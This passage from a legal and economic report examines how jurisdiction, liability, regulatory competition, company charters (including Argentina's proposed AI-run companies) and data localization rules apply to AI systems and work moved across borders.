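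If a foreign vendor keeps selling to Germany, its creditors can seize the money that its German customers owe it. A German insurer with a contract worth 2 million euros a year, for example, owes the vendor about 167,000 euros on each monthly invoice. The insurer can withhold payment if it has its own claim against the vendor, and policyholders who win a German judgment against the vendor can ask the court to redirect the payments to them. A vendor can therefore avoid such losses completely only by giving up the German market.

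Businesses can further improve their chances of enforcement by agreeing to arbitration, in which a private panel decides the dispute. More than 170 countries enforce the panel's decisions, called awards, under the New York Convention of 1958. In Mumbai, the insurer would have a much better chance of enforcing an award than a German judgment.

### Liable substitutes inside the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly solves the problem of absent defendants by also making someone inside the EU liable. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex.

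If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A seller is also liable if the victim asks who is responsible in the EU and the seller fails to name anyone within a month. Some online marketplaces are liable on the same terms. No contract can exclude or limit this liability.

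The directive was designed for goods that pass through warehouses, but a foreign vendor can sell access to an agent online without a warehouse and perhaps without an importer. The EU AI Act, whose reach a later section covers, may help here. Yew and colleagues note that it requires some providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and that representative could probably be held liable under the directive. But the directive requires neither insurance nor a minimum level of assets, so a vendor that can't pay damages could appoint a representative that can't pay them either.

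The directive mostly doesn't cover the insurer's two mistakes in any case, because it compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A wrongly refused claim causes a purely financial loss, and a leak is a breach of privacy. The directive would cover the fire in Leipzig, and might cover an injury to a patient whose treatment an agent wrongly refused to approve.

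In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove and so might have helped with losses like these. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that firms could avoid liability under the draft by adding a "token" human to the process.

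### Where Stability AI trained its model

The location of the computers can decide a copyright case because copyright is territorial. British copyright, for example, restricts copying in Britain but not in the United States. Rome II accordingly makes an exception for intellectual property and applies the law of the country whose protection the owner claims. An owner who relies on British copyright therefore has to show an infringement in Britain.

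Getty Images could not show this when it sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (McDonagh, 2026) notes that Stability is registered in Britain and had developers there. But the company had used computers abroad, which PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright* reports were mainly clusters rented from Amazon. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), both sides accepted that the training took place in the United States and involved copying Getty's works.

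Getty dropped its claim over training near the end of the trial, in June 2025, because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. It dropped a related claim over its database for similar reasons, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains. To prevent this from being mistaken for a ruling, the judge, Joanna Smith, required the order dismissing the claims to record that Getty fought them up to closing submissions "and then abandoned" them (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, order of December 16, 2025). No British court has yet decided whether training a model on copyrighted works without a license is lawful.

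The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, issued on November 4, 2025, addressed Getty's indirect challenge to the model's training. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability had imported such a copy by letting people in Britain download the model.

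Smith agreed that the ban can cover intangible things such as model weights, but she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Both sides' experts agreed that the weights don't store Getty's images, and the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that they are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. A week later, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized German song lyrics and that this was copying. The cases concerned different models and evidence, so some models trained abroad might still count as infringing copies in Britain.

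Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because she thought the appeal had a real chance of success. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a developer could still train a model abroad but would risk liability if it offered the model for download in Britain. A developer that kept the model on foreign servers and only let British customers send it prompts might avoid liability, because no copy of the model would enter the country.

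The part of the case that Getty won did not depend on where the servers were. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with something like Getty's watermark on them. Smith concluded that at least one user in Britain had probably generated such an image with these versions, and she found trademark infringement in three examples. She held Stability responsible, not the users who had typed the prompts. She called her findings limited, but they show that training a model abroad doesn't protect a company from liability for what the model produces for British customers.

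Stability's choice of location changed which copyright law applied to its training, but did not end its legal risk. British law allows copying for data mining without permission only in noncommercial research. In the United States, developers can rely on the broader defense of fair use, which has limits. A judge there ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated books. Getty is also suing Stability in California, where it plans to use the British court's findings of fact, according to Pinsent Masons.

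All this concerns training, so the insurer has no reason to move its agents, but developers have a reason to train in a country with lenient copyright rules. They can then sell the finished model almost anywhere.

The EU is trying to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training models in countries with weaker copyright rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting publishers' opt-outs from data mining. According to the act's preamble, this applies to every provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. But the preamble is not binding on its own, and the duty to have a policy does not itself give copyright holders, such as photographers, a right to claim damages.

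Whether EU copyright law extends to AI training abroad is still open. The question came up in the first generative AI case to reach the European Court of Justice, in which Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, asked Google at the hearing where the training had taken place, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. In asking, he assumed that under Rome II the law of the country where the training took place would apply.

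*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), published on November 3, includes a part on training outside the EU. But he advises the court not to answer the questions on training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he thinks that Gemini can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves news articles in real time to answer users. He also considers that EU law can regulate this without reaching beyond EU territory. His opinion doesn't bind the court.

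## AI-run companies and competition between states for AI business

If developers prefer to train models where copyright law is lenient, governments have a reason to relax their copyright rules. Japan widened its copyright exception for data analysis in 2018, and Singapore followed in 2021. In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception for commercial AI training, partly to persuade developers to train in Britain. Economists call it regulatory competition when governments change their rules to attract or keep firms, money or people that could go elsewhere.

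### When competition becomes a race

Competition between governments can improve their rules. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that households discipline local governments by moving to towns whose taxes and services suit them. Firms can discipline countries in the same way. If Germany required a license for claims software that mainly protected established suppliers, newcomers could set up in France, and Germany might then drop the requirement. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court took a more pessimistic view in 1933, writing that American states competing to charter companies had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

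Suppose Germany and France each host AI business that brings in 10 million euros a year, and 6 million of it would move to the other country for a lighter safety rule. Without a safety rule, careless agents do 5 million euros of harm a year to the residents of each country. A strict rule prevents the harm from every agent it covers. The table gives each country's yearly result in millions of euros, with Germany's first. The figures are invented.

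| Germany | France | Rule tied to the server | Rule tied to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Strict | Lax | 1 / 11 | 10 / 5 |
| Lax | Strict | 11 / 1 | 5 / 10 |
| Lax | Lax | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

If the rule depends on where the server is, a strict Germany next to a lax France keeps 4 million euros of business. The agents that left still serve Germans, now without any rule, and do 60 percent of the old harm, or 3 million, which leaves Germany with 1 million. France has 16 million of business and 5 million of harm, which leaves it with 11 million. Each country therefore does better by being lax, whatever the other does. It gets 11 million instead of 10 million next to a strict neighbor, and 5 million instead of 1 million next to a lax one. Each ends up with 5 million, although each would have 10 million if both stayed strict.

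If the rule instead covers every agent that serves people in the country, a firm gains nothing by crossing the border, so no business moves. Germany gets 10 million euros with a strict rule and 5 million without one, whatever France does. The race occurs only if the rule depends on something the firm can move and the business that would move is worth more than the harm the rule prevents. If Germany alone relaxed its rule and only 3 million euros of business moved there, it would have 13 million of business and 5 million of harm. That leaves 8 million, less than the 10 million it had before.

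In the earlier tax example, hosting the insurer's agents would bring Germany only about 18,000 euros a year in profit tax. No parliament would rewrite a law for that, but a data center that serves thousands of such customers is worth much more.

### Comply, evade or leave

The model assumes that firms never leave the German market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold drop that assumption in the game mentioned earlier. A company that faces a rule can comply, evade it and risk tougher enforcement, or leave the market. The game can end with no rule, with compliance, with some companies evading while others comply, or with withdrawal.

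A company deciding whether to comply with a rule has to consider how the government is likely to respond. In an invented example, complying with a German rule would cost the US developer 300,000 euros a year, while evading it through foreign subsidiaries would cost 100,000. If Germany fines evaders 1 million euros, the developer saves money by evading only if it puts the chance of a fine below 20 percent. Since it earns 500,000 euros from the insurer's contract, it would rather comply than leave. If compliance cost 600,000, it would either leave or evade the rule and risk the fine.

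In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access four weeks later.

*AI regulation* takes its historical cases from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. Lancieri and colleagues use China's censorship laws as an example of companies withdrawing from a market, since Google and Meta left instead of complying. This describes Google, which moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010, better than Meta, whose Facebook site China blocked in 2009.

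Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's privacy authority as their example of a captured regulator, one that serves the industry it regulates. It is the lead EU privacy regulator for many American technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Dublin. It fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in 2023, but only after the EU's joint board of privacy regulators overruled its view that no fine was necessary. The other countries' regulators could correct Ireland's leniency because the law gave them a vote.

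Governments brought their merger review rules closer together through the OECD and the International Competition Network, because one country can block a merger between global companies and this was costly. Lancieri and colleagues think industrial policy is now pulling those rules apart again.

They consider four possible worldwide outcomes for AI. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage, agree on common rules, follow the strictest large market (the "Brussels effect", covered in a later section), or split into separate national systems. They expect a partial split, in which states insist on their own rules for things like compute and training data but cooperate where they benefit from it. They think an American executive order of January 2025 that withdrew earlier safety measures may encourage companies to move to the United States. They worry most that countries will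 converge on the rules the industry prefers, which corresponds to the row of the table where both are lax.

Tying a rule to the customer doesn't remove this pressure entirely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and said the change would help European competitiveness, although the act also binds foreign suppliers. Domestic developers usually sell at home first, so strict rules there can slow them down even if they can't escape those rules by moving.

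### Warnings that AI will leave

Companies and officials often warn that regulation will drive AI away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Google has told the US government that the competition is global and that "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

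In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules noticeably slow developers down, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The House committees' finding in 2026 that American companies choose Chinese models because they work well also suggests that leads don't last.

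Abiri's evidence that rules cost little comes mostly from environmental law. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed that research in 2017 and found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But a steelworks is far harder to move than an AI agent, so this evidence may understate the effect of a rule tied to the server's location. Abiri also writes that investment flows toward regulated markets. His figures don't fit this claim well, since they show more investment in the United States than in China, which had binding rules on generative AI in 2024 when the United States had no comparable federal law. Market size, capital markets and export controls surely explain much of the gap, but the figures are not evidence that rules attract investment.

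His rebuttal is more convincing on whether deregulation wins a national contest than on whether firms will relocate. Altman's warning was about a rule that applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so OpenAI could have escaped the rule only by leaving a market of about 450 million people.

### Ships under borrowed flags

In shipping, the firm can choose the connecting factor, which is the ship's flag. On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, including its rules on safety and crews. Open registries accept ships regardless of their owners' nationality. American owners began moving ships to Panama in the 1920s, some so that passengers could drink during Prohibition. According to UN Trade and Development, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands registered about 46 percent of the world's shipping capacity in 2023. Owners register more than 70 percent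 of capacity outside their own countries.

The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, much as tax rules require a company registered in a tax haven to have real activity there. This requirement has had little effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other states can't refuse to recognize a ship's flag because the link is weak.

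Much of the harm falls on the crews. A German owner who registers a ship in Liberia can hire the whole crew abroad at their home countries' wages, and German redundancy law doesn't protect them. Some owners stop paying their crews and leave them on board. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, counted 312 abandoned ships with more than 3,000 seafarers in 2024, and about 90 percent of the ships flew what it calls flags of convenience. The federation campaigns against these registries and decides which ones count, so the share is only a rough guide.

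Governments responded by inspecting ships in port. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, broke up off Brittany. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed in Paris to check foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors can hold a ship without the flag state's permission until the owner fixes its faults. They also apply the main international conventions to ships whose flag states never joined them. The Paris group ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships under badly ranked flags face more inspections, and repeat offenders can lose access to the region's ports.

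A registry can therefore attract owners by enforcing the rules, because its ships lose less time in port. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are both on the group's list of good performers. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, who studied these registries in *Flagging Standards* (2006), called the result a race to the middle.

Port inspections raised minimum standards but didn't restore national employment law. Since 2013 inspectors have also enforced an international convention on hours of rest and the right to a trip home. Governments later added insurance against abandonment to the convention, but abandonments have kept rising, partly because inspectors see only ships that come into port. The International Labour Organization's recommended basic wage for an able seafarer is $690 a month in 2026, far below German pay.

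An AI agent has to reach customers to earn money, as a ship has to reach ports, so the customer's country could inspect the agent much as port inspectors check ships. A German regulator could submit test claims to the insurer's agents from an office in Bonn. An inspector in Rotterdam can walk into a ship's engine room, but the German regulator would find it much harder to see the logs on a server in Mumbai.

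### Company charters

A company can change its legal home even more cheaply than a ship can. In the United States, the law of the state that charters a company governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. New Jersey led in chartering companies until Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its law in 1913, after which companies went to Delaware. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies now have Delaware charters, and fees from chartered companies supply more than a fifth of the state's general revenue.

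In 1974 the former securities regulator William Cary argued that Delaware attracts companies by favoring the managers, who choose the state, over the shareholders. The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company incorporated in a state with bad law, so managers who chose badly would find it harder to raise money. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter. Guhan Subramanian showed in 2004 that the advantage was limited to smaller companies and had disappeared by the late 1990s.

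Winter's mechanism protects only people who set a price before they join, as shareholders do when they buy shares. The woman in Leipzig with the flooded kitchen doesn't look up where her insurer's software supplier is chartered, and the people whose medical files leaked never dealt with the supplier.

For a long time Delaware had no serious rivals. That changed after a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, in January 2024. Musk moved SpaceX's charter to Texas, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move Tesla's there too. Dropbox and Roblox chose Nevada, where directors are personally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of the law. Coinbase announced a move to Texas. In 2025 Texas allowed public companies to require that shareholders own up to 3 percent of the shares before they sue managers on the company's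 behalf. At Tesla, 3 percent is worth tens of billions of dollars. Delaware responded in March 2025 by making it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits. Its supreme court restored Musk's pay package that December, after Tesla had left.

This competition looks more like Cary's race to the bottom than Winter's race to the top, though shareholders did vote for many of the moves. It is limited to company law. A firm that moves its charter from Delaware to Texas keeps the same employment, tax and product rules, because those depend on where its workers, profits and customers are.

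The EU has seen the same competition between states on a smaller scale. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that a Danish couple had set up to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Entrepreneurs from other EU countries, many of them German, founded over 67,000 British limited companies between 2003 and 2006. Germany responded in 2008 by introducing a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. These changes made companies cheaper to start but gave creditors less protection.

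### Companies without people

Company law becomes more important to AI labor if software can run the company as well as do its work. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that competition for charters makes such companies impossible to stop. An algorithmic entity, in his sense, is a company that an algorithm controls without any human above it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

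1. American states issue charters without checking who will control the company.
2. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose fees, and the founders would register elsewhere.
3. The company could still do business in the state with the ban, because states recognize one another's companies.
4. A ban would therefore work only if nearly every place that issues charters adopted it.

LoPucki expects criminals to be among the first users of AI-run companies. A court can't imprison an algorithm, and the algorithm doesn't fear disgrace or death. It can also run many companies at once and move assets between them, so these companies would usually be judgment-proof, meaning that creditors couldn't collect on court judgments against them.

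Shawn Bayern, another law professor, had described how to create such a company under existing law. A person founds a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company that needs no board of directors. She writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, puts money into the company, and resigns as its only member. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the founder can change in the agreement. If a court disagreed, two such companies could own each other, so that each had a member.

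Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, rejects this reading of the statutes. He doubts that courts would let a founder turn a business form into legal personhood for software, and legislators could quickly amend the text if they did. Ordinary corporations are a harder route because Delaware and Germany both require their directors to be human.

The best reply to LoPucki addresses his third step. A charter is useful only if other places recognize the company, and they can set conditions for doing so, as ports did with ships. The company also needs a bank account, and banks in most countries have to identify the people behind a corporate customer. However, cryptocurrency lets software hold money without a bank, and the United States has poor records on company ownership, where the Treasury dropped its reporting duty for domestic companies in 2025. A founder could also put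 her name on the account and then never look at it again.

### Argentina's bill

Some governments are inviting these companies to register. Wyoming has let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions through software on a blockchain, register as LLCs since 2021. The Marshall Islands, which already had a ship registry, did the same in 2022. President Javier Milei's government in Argentina wants to go further and offer what it calls "non-human corporations".

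On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a note by the law firm Marval, explains that a company could do business through AI agents without any employees if it put the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a special company type for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Companies could choose foreign law and arbitration for their internal disputes. Public registries could not issue rules that restrict what the new law allows, which would make it hard for them to add safeguards later.

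The bill requires more human involvement than Milei's slogan suggests. According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), human shareholders would be optional, but even the DAO type would need a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature. It would also need a human founder, called a promoter, with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

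The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. After that, the company's own assets have to cover its debts and any harm its software causes. Its human administrators are liable only if they act in bad faith, abuse their powers, or break the law, the company's statutes or their instructions. If an Argentine DAO leaked the 10,000 medical files in the insurer example, the victims couldn't collect from the promoter. Inspectors could ask how the company's software works, but they would need a court order to see the parts that are trade secrets.

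Argentina offers investors tax breaks under separate laws. A 2024 scheme known by its Spanish initials, RIGI, gives projects above $200 million a corporate tax rate of 25 percent instead of 35 and promises not to change the terms for 30 years. In October 2025, OpenAI and an Argentine energy company announced plans under the scheme for a data center worth up to $25 billion. Hosting data centers is a separate business from registering AI-run companies, which could run their agents anywhere.

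The bill met strong criticism. At a Senate hearing in June, speakers raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, answered that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The Economist attacked the plan in August, and Milei shared the article with evident pride (La Nación, *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist*, 2026). Experts consulted by the Spanish news agency EFE called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

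Daniel Vítolo, who used to run the companies registry in Buenos Aires, thinks the press has exaggerated what the bill does, since AI has no legal personality in Argentina. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he proposes giving AI legal personality in order to regulate it. He seems right about the DAO provisions, which leave humans in the administration, but the automated company was the more radical part of the bill.

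The government then retreated on that part. On August 20, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, had announced a change that would rule out companies with no human involvement. Someone would have to be responsible for each automated company, but she said this could be a legal person with the expertise to control the systems, which means another company. Unless the final text requires a human to be ultimately responsible, one automated company could be responsible for another, much as LoPucki predicted.

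A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but puts human responsibility in its title. Neither is likely to become law this year. Perfil's *El Gobierno publicó en el Boletín Oficial el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026) lists the eleven matters on Congress's agenda for December, and the companies reform isn't among them. In an extraordinary session, Congress can consider only matters the government has listed.

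Even if the bill passes, an Argentine charter may give a company's owners little protection in Germany. For companies from outside the EU, German courts usually apply the law of the place where the managers run the business. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court treated a Swiss company managed from Germany as a partnership, which makes the owners personally liable. If the owner of an Argentine automated company supervised it from Cologne, a court could hold her liable in the same way. If no one supervised it, the test would not identify a place, because it assumes that managers are people who work somewhere. A 1954 treaty exempts American companies from the test, so a founder who wanted protection from personal liability in Germany would do better with an American LLC.

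### Bidding for data centers

States compete hardest for data centers, which bring construction work and local tax revenue. At least 36 American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes subsidies. It reports that Texas's estimate of the exemption's cost in 2025 rose from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

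The sales tax exemption is valuable because operators replace servers every few years. Suppose an operator fills a 100-megawatt site with $3 billion of servers (an invented figure). At a 6 percent sales tax rate, the exemption saves it $180 million each time it buys a new set. Over five years, Virginia's new electricity tax would offset about $48 million of the savings.

Estimates differ on how often such offers decide where companies build. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, concluded from a review of earlier research that typical incentives decide between 2 and 25 percent of location choices. The auditors' figure could still be right for data centers, which spend far more on taxable equipment than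 most businesses and can serve customers from several states. But if Virginia's exemption works because other states have one too, the states are in the bottom row of the table, where none gains much of an advantage and all lose the revenue. The EU limits such bidding among its members by requiring the Commission's approval for most large subsidies, and the United States has no equivalent.

Data centers also create few permanent jobs relative to the subsidies they receive. In 2016 Good Jobs First examined 11 large subsidy deals and found that they cost an average of $1.95 million per job. As the costs have grown, states have begun to tax what operators can't easily move. In 2025 Minnesota ended its tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use but extended the one for their equipment, a compromise similar to Virginia's.

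Governments also offer lighter rules or faster permits. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law that lets the state restrict private use of computing resources only where necessary for a compelling public interest. Britain promises quicker planning approval and grid connections in designated AI growth zones. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers on its territory under another country's law.

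## Data localization and control over servers abroad

A government can require AI work to stay in the country instead of competing for it. Governments rarely impose this rule on the work itself, but many impose it on data, and an AI agent has to read a claim before it can settle it. If German law confined the insurer's claim files to Germany, the agents would have to run there too.

The OECD paper *A Preliminary Mapping of Data Localisation Measures* (2022) defines data localization as an explicit requirement to store or process data within a country's territory. METI, Japan's economy ministry, lists several reasons for such rules, including access to information for the authorities, national security and the growth of a domestic digital industry. A government that taxes AI work might also want them to keep that work from moving abroad, since the insurer in the earlier example could escape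 the 20 percent levy on German servers only if it were allowed to send its files out of the country.

### Storing, processing and sending

The mildest data localization rules require companies to keep a copy of their records in the country. METI's example is Sweden's Accounting Act of 1999, which doesn't stop companies from storing or processing the same records elsewhere, so a Swedish firm's AI agents could do its bookkeeping in Mumbai.

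India's rule for payment data is stricter. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store this data only in India, so that it would have full access as their supervisor. It later explained that companies may still process payments abroad if they delete the data there and bring it back within a day. Clerks might struggle to meet that deadline, but an AI agent needs the data for a few minutes at most and doesn't have to keep any of it, so companies can still move the AI work abroad.

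Requiring data to be processed domestically keeps the work that uses it in the country. In 2011, China's central bank told banks to store, process and analyze within China the personal financial information they collect there and, with some exceptions, not to send it abroad. An AI agent that reads this information therefore has to run in China. Chinese regulators have since allowed more ways to send data abroad.

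The EU lets personal data leave under conditions. Data can go most easily to countries whose protection the European Commission has formally found adequate. India isn't one of them, so to run its agents in Mumbai the insurer would have to sign the Commission's standard contract clauses with its supplier and check that Indian law allows the supplier to comply with them. The legal work adds to F, the one-off cost of moving. If a contractor in Manila employed the ten supervisors, the EU's conditions would apply to them too, because European data protection authorities would treat their reading of the files on a screen as a transfer, even if the files stayed on a server in Frankfurt.

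A country can enforce location rules only if it has some hold over the company. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because the company hadn't complied with its data storage rule, and lifted the ban a year later. The ban worked because Mastercard wanted Indian customers.

### Counts and costs

*The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (2023), another OECD paper, found close to 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than half of them adopted since 2015. The Hinrich Foundation gives the exact count as 96, plus four drafts. More than two-thirds of the measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data out, and most of the strict ones came from countries outside the OECD. The count treats a Swedish rule about accounting records the same as a Chinese rule for every bank, so it doesn't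 measure how much data the rules cover, let alone how much AI work.

The OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) estimates the effects of data rules by combining a business questionnaire with econometric estimates and feeding the results into the World Trade Organization's trade model. ITIF's *Data Flow Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025) summarizes the method. In the model, world output would be 4.5 percent lower and exports 8.5 percent lower if every country closed its borders to data. If every country let data flow with safeguards, output would be about 1.8 percent higher. If no country had any rules, output would fall by almost 1 percent, because customers would trust foreign suppliers less.

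The last result depends heavily on the model's assumed value of trust, and no government proposes the first scenario. The cost to a single firm is easier to calculate. For the insurer, regional processing adds roughly 180,000 euros a year (an invented figure) to the price of its agents.

According to the 2023 OECD paper, companies in payments, cloud computing and air travel say that localization raises their costs, and that it can also increase fraud and security risks and make them less resilient. Ukraine illustrates the resilience problem. Its parliament lifted restrictions on keeping government data abroad about a week before Russia's invasion in February 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary hearing, Amazon's cloud company AWS then helped secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities within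 hours, putting them out of reach of missiles.

### An email account in Ireland

In 2013 the US government served a warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State for emails from an account it believed drug traffickers were using. Microsoft had stored the emails in Ireland and argued that American law didn't apply there. The case reached the Supreme Court but ended without a ruling (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

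An appeals court had sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice complained in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) that some providers then refused to hand over data stored abroad, even for investigations of crimes committed in the United States by US citizens. In March 2018, a few weeks after the Supreme Court had heard the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant, which ended the dispute with Microsoft.

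In this case, Ireland had power over the data center, which it could search, inspect or cut off from electricity. The United States had power over the company, because it could order managers in Washington State to fetch the emails, and they could do so without anyone going to Ireland. A government usually needed someone in Dublin to get a paper file from Dublin, but with cloud storage, power over the company is often enough.

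American investigators still need a judge to approve a warrant for the content of emails, and an American court has no power over a foreign company that has too few dealings with the United States. The law also doesn't define control. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) argues that this has caused confusion. The definition matters when, for example, a German subsidiary of an American company holds the data. The act applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Running AI agents for paying customers probably counts as processing, so the act would cover the insurer's developer wherever its servers are.

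Other governments claim the same power. The Department of Justice points out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had more than 60 members in 2019, requires each member to be able to order companies on its territory to produce data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. Since August 2026 an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state order a cloud provider that serves the EU to produce data for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. A German prosecutor could use such an order to get claim files that had been moved to Mumbai.

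### Three agreements on transfers

EU courts have spent a decade on the reverse problem of what happens to Europeans' data once an American company holds it. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, the European Court of Justice struck down the first agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States freely. It struck down the second, Privacy Shield, on July 16, 2020 (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). The court objected that American intelligence agencies could collect more data from American companies than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent court where they could challenge this.

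The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, set up a special review court for such complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the General Court upheld it on September 3, 2025. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule.

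The framework relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to hold companies to their promises. Critics have since gained a new argument from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's organization responded with the headline *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission in July to review the agreement and that Schrems is preparing another case. The officials in charge on both sides answered that the ruling doesn't change the FTC's duty to enforce the promises.

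The EU-US Data Privacy Framework stands until a court annuls it. More than 3,700 organizations use it, and companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses if they lost it. But the EU's Court of Justice has annulled both earlier agreements, so a cautious insurer would allow for the risk that it annuls this one too. Sending files to Virginia would then take much the same paperwork as sending them to Mumbai. The uncertainty also shortens the time over which the insurer can expect a move to pay off.

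### American clouds in Europe

The United States keeps its power over an American hosting company even when the data is stored in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's general counsel whether he could guarantee that data from French public bodies would never go to the US government. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not.

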